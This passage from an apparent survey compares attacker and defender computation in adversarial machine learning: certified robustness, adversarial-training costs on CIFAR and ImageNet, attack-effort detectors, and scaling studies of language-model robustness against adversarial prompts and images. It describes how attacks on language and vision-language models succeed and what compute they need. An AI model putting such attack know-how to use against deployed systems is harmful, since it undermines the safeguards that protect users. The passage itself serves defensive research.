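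Other methods reduce the time per certificate. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear version of the network and is nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) is 9 to 12 times faster than the diffusion methods on ImageNet but certifies fewer pictures.

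*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a clean accuracy of 72.3% on ImageNet and a certified accuracy of 24.8% at a radius of 2, compared with Cohen and colleagues' 19%. On CIFAR-10, it reports a certified accuracy of 44.3% at a radius of 0.75. If these results hold up, the loss of clean accuracy has shrunk much more than the certified radius has grown. However, they need checking, because the method certifies some CIFAR-10 pictures at a radius of 2 with σ = 0.25, while the standard formula gives a radius of at most about 0.95 for that much noise and 100,000 copies. The larger certificates must therefore depend on something other than the vote.

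Another approach avoids sampling by limiting how much the network can amplify a change. If no change of length d can move the output by more than K·d, then an output at distance m from the decision boundary has a certified radius of m/K. Multiplying the layers' limits gives a simple upper limit on K, but it is usually far too high. For ten layers that can each double a change, it is 1,024. Orthogonal matrices, which preserve length, keep each layer's limit at 1, but until recently they were slow to train. Most such networks had at most 32 million weights and did poorly on ImageNet.

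In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) found a faster way to keep the matrices orthogonal during training, which adds at most five matrix multiplications to each update. They trained networks with one to two billion weights on ImageNet and raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1 by up to 8 points over earlier networks of this kind. Accuracy kept improving as their networks grew, whereas the gains from earlier designs soon levelled off. The certificates are exact proofs, so they have no sampling error and don't require thousands of noisy copies of each input. Most of the defender's computation therefore shifts from certifying each prediction to training and running a much larger network.

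## How do the attacker's costs compare with the defender's?

The defender does a large amount of computation once, for adversarial training, while the attacker does a small amount for each input. Both can be measured in gradient passes, the unit that *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses to compare attacks.

### The break-even point

Over 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, PGD-7 training takes 80 million passes and ordinary training 10 million, so the defence adds 70 million. A PGD-20 attack takes 20 passes per picture. The attacker has therefore spent as much as the defence added after attacking

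70,000,000 / 20 = 3.5 million pictures.

In Shafahi and colleagues' measurements, PGD-7 training took 4,638 minutes (about 77 hours) longer than ordinary training on one graphics processor. At the same speed, a PGD-20 attack takes about 0.08 seconds per picture.

The break-even point depends heavily on each side's methods. The table compares each kind of adversarial training with ordinary training for the same number of epochs.

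| Training | Extra passes | Attack | Pictures at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, 200 epochs | 70 million | 20 passes | 3.5 million |
| PGD-7, 200 epochs | 70 million | 1,000 passes, as in AutoAttack's two Auto-PGD attacks | 70,000 |
| PGD-7, 10 epochs | 3.5 million | 20 passes | 175,000 |
| One step from a random start, 15 epochs | 0.75 million | 20 passes | 37,500 |

Free training adds no passes, so its break-even point is zero.

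### Why the ratio does not decide who wins

The computation an attacker needs per success includes the failed attempts. PGD-20, which uses 20 passes per picture, fooled Mądry and colleagues' hardened CIFAR-10 network on about 48% of the pictures the network had classified correctly, so each success took 42 passes on average. FGSM fooled it on only 36% but uses one pass per picture, so each success took 2.8 passes. On the undefended network, FGSM needed 1.5 passes per success.

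Adversarial training therefore less than doubled the work needed to cause a mistake for an attacker who doesn't care which picture the network gets wrong. It is a much bigger obstacle to an attacker who needs the network to misread one particular picture. About half of the pictures withstood PGD-20, and Shafahi and colleagues found that using 100 steps instead of 20 lowered the network's accuracy by only half a percentage point.

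The value of a successful attack also matters. At the speed above, 42 passes take 0.17 seconds, which costs about a two-hundredth of a cent if a graphics processor costs $1 an hour. An attack therefore pays off even if a success is worth very little. The defender should compare the 77 hours of extra training with the harm it prevents. If a mistake could cause a car crash, the training is worth paying for even if the attacker spends almost nothing.

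Some attackers also do less computing per attack than the pass count implies. One 3D-printed object can fool a classifier many times after a single round of optimisation. In a query-based attack, the target's machines do much of the computing, so the attacker's cost depends on what the service charges.

Finally, some defences add computation to every prediction, whereas the attacker needs computation only for the pictures they attack. An ordinary prediction takes one forward pass, which is about a third as much computation as a gradient pass. Randomised smoothing with 100 noisy copies adds 99 forward passes, equivalent to 33 gradient passes and more than a PGD-20 attack. After about 2.1 million predictions, the defender has used another 70 million gradient passes' worth of computation.

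### What a stronger training attack buys

Shafahi and colleagues varied the strength of the training attack on CIFAR-100, which has images the same size as CIFAR-10's but 100 classes. They tested each network at a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Minutes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 811 | 78.8% | 0.0% |
| PGD-2 | 2,053 | 67.9% | 17.1% |
| PGD-7 | 5,157 | 59.9% | 22.8% |
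| Free, m = 6 | 791 | 64.9% | 23.7% |
| Free, m = 8 | 780 | 62.1% | 25.9% |

PGD-2 added 73 minutes of training for each point of robust accuracy it gained over ordinary training. Going from PGD-2 to PGD-7 added 546 minutes per point. The clean accuracy lost for each point of robust accuracy also grew, from 0.6 points to 1.4.

The PGD-7 network took two and a half times as long to train as the PGD-2 network, but attacking it took only about a fifth more computation. PGD-20 fooled the PGD-2 network on 75% of the pictures it had classified correctly, and the PGD-7 network on 62%, so the average number of passes per successful attack rose from about 27 to 32.

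These diminishing returns may come partly from the training method. Free training beat PGD-7 on all three measures in about the time of ordinary training. Shafahi and colleagues took their PGD code from Mądry and colleagues. Better training settings later improved PGD-7 considerably on CIFAR-10, so they might have improved it here too.

A defender can instead strengthen the training attack by giving it a larger perturbation budget, but the gains shrink in the same way. In *AdvMS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that training small CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 2/255 greatly reduced the attacks' success rate. Each further increase in the budget helped less, and clean accuracy kept falling.

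One proposed defence uses more training and storage to lose less accuracy. It stores several adversarially trained networks and picks one at random for each input. With five networks, it cut an attack's success rate from 100% to about 25% and lost less than 3 percentage points of accuracy on clean inputs. A single adversarially trained network lost 15 points for the same protection. The defender has to train and store all five networks, but each prediction uses only one. The result needs stronger tests, because the evaluation used only FGSM and two forms of PGD, and similar tests had overstated the strength of earlier random defences.

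### Is attacking easier in principle?

In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved that, for ReLU networks, the attacker's problem of deciding whether any permitted change alters the network's answer is NP-complete. The defender has to decide whether any choice of weights makes the network withstand every permitted change. They proved that this problem is complete for a class called Σ₂ᴾ, even when the network has to be robust on only one input. Most researchers believe that Σ₂ᴾ is harder than NP, which would mean that even a machine that solved every NP problem instantly could not solve the defender's problem efficiently.

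The proofs concern the worst case and use networks built to imitate logical formulas. Ordinary networks may be easier to defend, and adversarial training makes them more robust. Marro and Lombardi suggest that the asymmetry helps explain why attackers keep breaking new defences, but masked gradients and weak testing explain most known failures more directly.

The asymmetry reverses if the defender works at prediction time, running an exact attack on every incoming picture and rejecting the picture if any change within ε gives it another label. An adversarial example made within ε of a correctly classified original cannot pass, because changing it back to the original alters its label. The attacker must instead make a larger change and find a misclassified picture whose label no change within ε would alter. The attacker then has to solve the Σ₂ᴾ problem, while the defender has to solve the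 NP one.

Running an exact attack on every picture is far too slow for large networks. Marro and Lombardi tried replacing it with seven ordinary attacks on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The smallest change these attacks found was, on average, 2.0% to 4.7% larger than the true minimum. Ordinary attacks may therefore be accurate enough for such a check, but the guarantee no longer holds.

### Measuring robustness by the attacker's effort

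Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Attack as Defense*, used this idea to build a practical detector. Most attacks stop soon after the picture crosses a decision boundary, so an adversarial example usually lies close to that boundary, and a second attack can easily change its label again. Harmless pictures tend to lie further away. Estimating the distance with an established method took 1,150 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture, so they instead counted the steps an attack needed to change the label.

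A defender can detect adversarial pictures by attacking every input and rejecting those whose label changes after few queries. On CIFAR-10, an iterative attack much like PGD needed an average of 14 queries to change the label of an adversarial picture and 65 for a harmless one. With a threshold of 35 queries, the detector caught 93.0% of adversarial pictures but could reject up to 26% of harmless ones. On MNIST, it caught 99.8% of adversarial digits and rejected at most about 10% of harmless ones. Checking a harmless CIFAR-10 picture can take the defender more steps than a PGD-20 attack takes the attacker.

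An attacker can respond by pushing the picture further past the boundary. In one set of CIFAR-10 tests, the detector gave nearly perfect scores against Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest change, but did much worse against FGSM, which uses the whole budget. Zhao and colleagues attribute the FGSM result to the weak classifier used in those tests, and the detector did better on a more accurate one. Against attackers who know about the detector, they recommend adding adversarial training and a second detector for large changes. These additions reduced the success rate of their own adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 from 72% to zero.

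Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, compare whole networks by the effort needed to attack them. They plot accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries. They consider a network whose accuracy falls to zero after 100 steps more resistant than one whose accuracy falls to zero after 10. They found that the order of two defences could change with the number of steps, so a single test setting is a poor basis for ranking them.

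Athalye and colleagues would call those two networks equally robust. For most attackers their view seems better, because 100 steps take less than half a second at the speed above. Effort matters once it exceeds what an attacker can manage, as it does in cryptography. Adding one bit to a secret key doubles the work of trying every key but adds almost no work for the legitimate user. No known defence makes adversarial examples harder to find while adding so little work for the defender.

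The effort a known attack needs is only an upper bound on what the best attack would need, just as an attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, which *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes. Masked gradients can make the gap between known and best attacks enormous. Even without them, the average number of queries needed to fool a standard ImageNet network fell more than eightfold within about a year, although the networks had not become weaker. Anyone who measures robustness by effort should therefore report the known attack that needs the least effort and expect the figure to fall. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure language models' robustness by the attacker's computation and find that the result depends strongly on which attack needs the least computation.

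### Training computation in language models

Text has no direct equivalent of a small ℓ∞ change, because a word cannot be changed by a tiny amount as a pixel can. Researchers instead limit how much text the attacker may add and check that the correct answer stays the same. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues used this approach to compare attackers' and defenders' computation directly. They fine-tuned language models with between 7.6 million and about 14 billion parameters (weights), mostly for classification tasks such as recognising spam.

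In one spam test, attacking a single message took a millionth of the computation used for the model's pretraining, its long initial training on general text. Such attacks succeeded about half the time. Adversarial training that used one hundred-thousandth of the pretraining computation reduced this to under 10%. The defender therefore used as much computation as an attacker would on ten messages, compared with 3.5 million pictures for PGD-7 on CIFAR-10.

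The two figures come from very different procedures. Howe and colleagues started from a finished model and attacked only 200 new examples in each round of training, rather than training from scratch and attacking every example in every epoch. Searching for an adversarial text also takes far more computation than 20 gradient passes on a small image.

Howe and colleagues then measured how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate as the defender trains for longer. They plotted the attacker's computation against the defender's on logarithmic scales, where a slope of 1 means that the attacker has to double their computation whenever the defender does. The slope was below 1 for every model size, so attacks succeed more often if both sides double their computation. At a slope of 0.5, for example, the attacker would need only about 1.4 times as much computation each time the defender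 doubled theirs.

Larger models narrowed the attacker's advantage. They needed fewer adversarial examples than small models to reach the same robustness, although each example took more computation. Attacking them also took more computation. Howe and colleagues think that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues, but they did not test models large enough to confirm this. Size alone was not a reliable defence. Without adversarial training, larger models were often more robust at classifying film reviews but sometimes less robust at recognising spam.

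### How the defender's bill grows with size

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed Howe and colleagues' data to find out how much computation a defence needs at each model size. He registered his method in advance, before looking at the outcomes. Let N be the number of parameters and C(N) the computation spent on adversarial training, including the search for adversarial examples, until at most 10% of attacks succeed. The result must hold at the next checkpoint as well, and accuracy on unaltered text must stay within two points of its starting value. Canale fitted

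C(N) = a · N^α,

where a is a constant. The exponent α is the rate at which the defence becomes more expensive with size, since doubling N multiplies C by 2^α. All the models saw the same amount of text in pretraining, so their pretraining computation is proportional to N. The defence's share of it is therefore proportional to N^(α − 1), which shrinks as models grow if α is below 1.

On the spam task, α was 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much defence computation. As a share of pretraining computation, defence computation fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model (7.6 million parameters) to 0.03% for the largest (2.6 billion). The number of training examples needed scaled as N^−0.42, so a model ten times as large needed 38% as many. On three other tasks α was between 0.35 and 0.49, although one of these results was too uncertain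 to establish that the share falls as models grow.

This result is compatible with Howe and colleagues' finding that attackers have the advantage. Their slope describes what happens when both sides spend more on a model of fixed size, whereas Canale's exponent describes how much the defender has to spend on models of different sizes when the number of attack steps is fixed.

Another weakness, which Canale points out, is that the smallest model trained for 60 rounds and the largest for only 5. This may have overstated the cost of defending small models and so lowered the estimate of α. The four smallest models trained for the same number of rounds, but using only those gives an interval of −0.37 to 0.87.

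No model trained on the weaker attack reached the 10% target against the stronger one, at any size or on any task. Even the best results left between 15% and 35% of attacks succeeding. Image networks trained with FGSM were similarly vulnerable to PGD. In both fields, computation spent training on the wrong attack may give little protection.

Other findings about image models apply only partly to language models. As with images, robustness to one kind of change gave limited protection against others. Howe and colleagues' larger models coped with a threat model slightly different from the one used in training, but no model coped reliably when the difference was greater. However, accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved during adversarial training, whereas on CIFAR-10 it normally falls. Howe and colleagues' tasks had only two possible answers and their attackers could only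 add text, so this does not prove that language models can be made robust without losing accuracy.

### Computation at answer time

A language model can also use more computation for each answer by reasoning for longer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini, two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, without adversarial training. They varied the attacker's resources and the length of the model's reasoning separately. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic, the attacks' success rate often fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning generally improves answers to ordinary questions too, so the defender doesn't have to give up accuracy.

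Longer reasoning worked less well when the rules were ambiguous. It did not reliably stop attackers who found requests on which even human judges disagreed about whether an answer broke the rules. CIFAR-10 has a milder version of this problem, since some changes within the usual limit on their size leave people unsure what a picture shows. Longer reasoning also did little against altered pictures, reducing the attacks' success rate only from 46% to 39% on a set of 200.

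Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that longer reasoning also makes smaller open models more robust, but only if the attacker cannot see the reasoning. When the attacker could see it, the defender's extra computation made the models less robust.

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, argue that extra computation mainly helps models that are already robust. They attacked three models that answer questions about pictures, using PGD to alter the picture and force a particular wrong answer. To spend more computation, they simply repeated the part of the prompt that contradicted the attacker's goal. The table gives the average number of PGD steps needed at an ℓ∞ budget of 64/255, eight times the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

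| Adversarial training | Steps without the added text | Steps with five copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Light, on the part that processes pictures | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Extensive | 25.4 | 63.2 |

At 16/255, the lightly trained model improved more, with the number of steps needed to fool it rising from 18.8 to 27.2. For the extensively trained model, 100 steps were not enough. McDonald and colleagues conclude that a model must be able to follow instructions about an altered picture before more computation can help it.

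A second experiment supports them less clearly. They asked the same models to reason step by step about 200 pictures altered to fool other networks. Accuracy rose by 9.5 and 11 points for the two adversarially trained models and by 6.5 points for the undefended one. Only the first two gains met their standard for statistical significance, but with only 200 pictures, the three gains are too close to show that the models really differ.

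This protection is limited when the attacker has the model's weights. At 64/255, the attack on the most robust model took about two and a half times as many steps with five copies of the added text, but that was only 38 more steps on average. The defender has to process the longer prompt for every question, even when nobody has attacked it.
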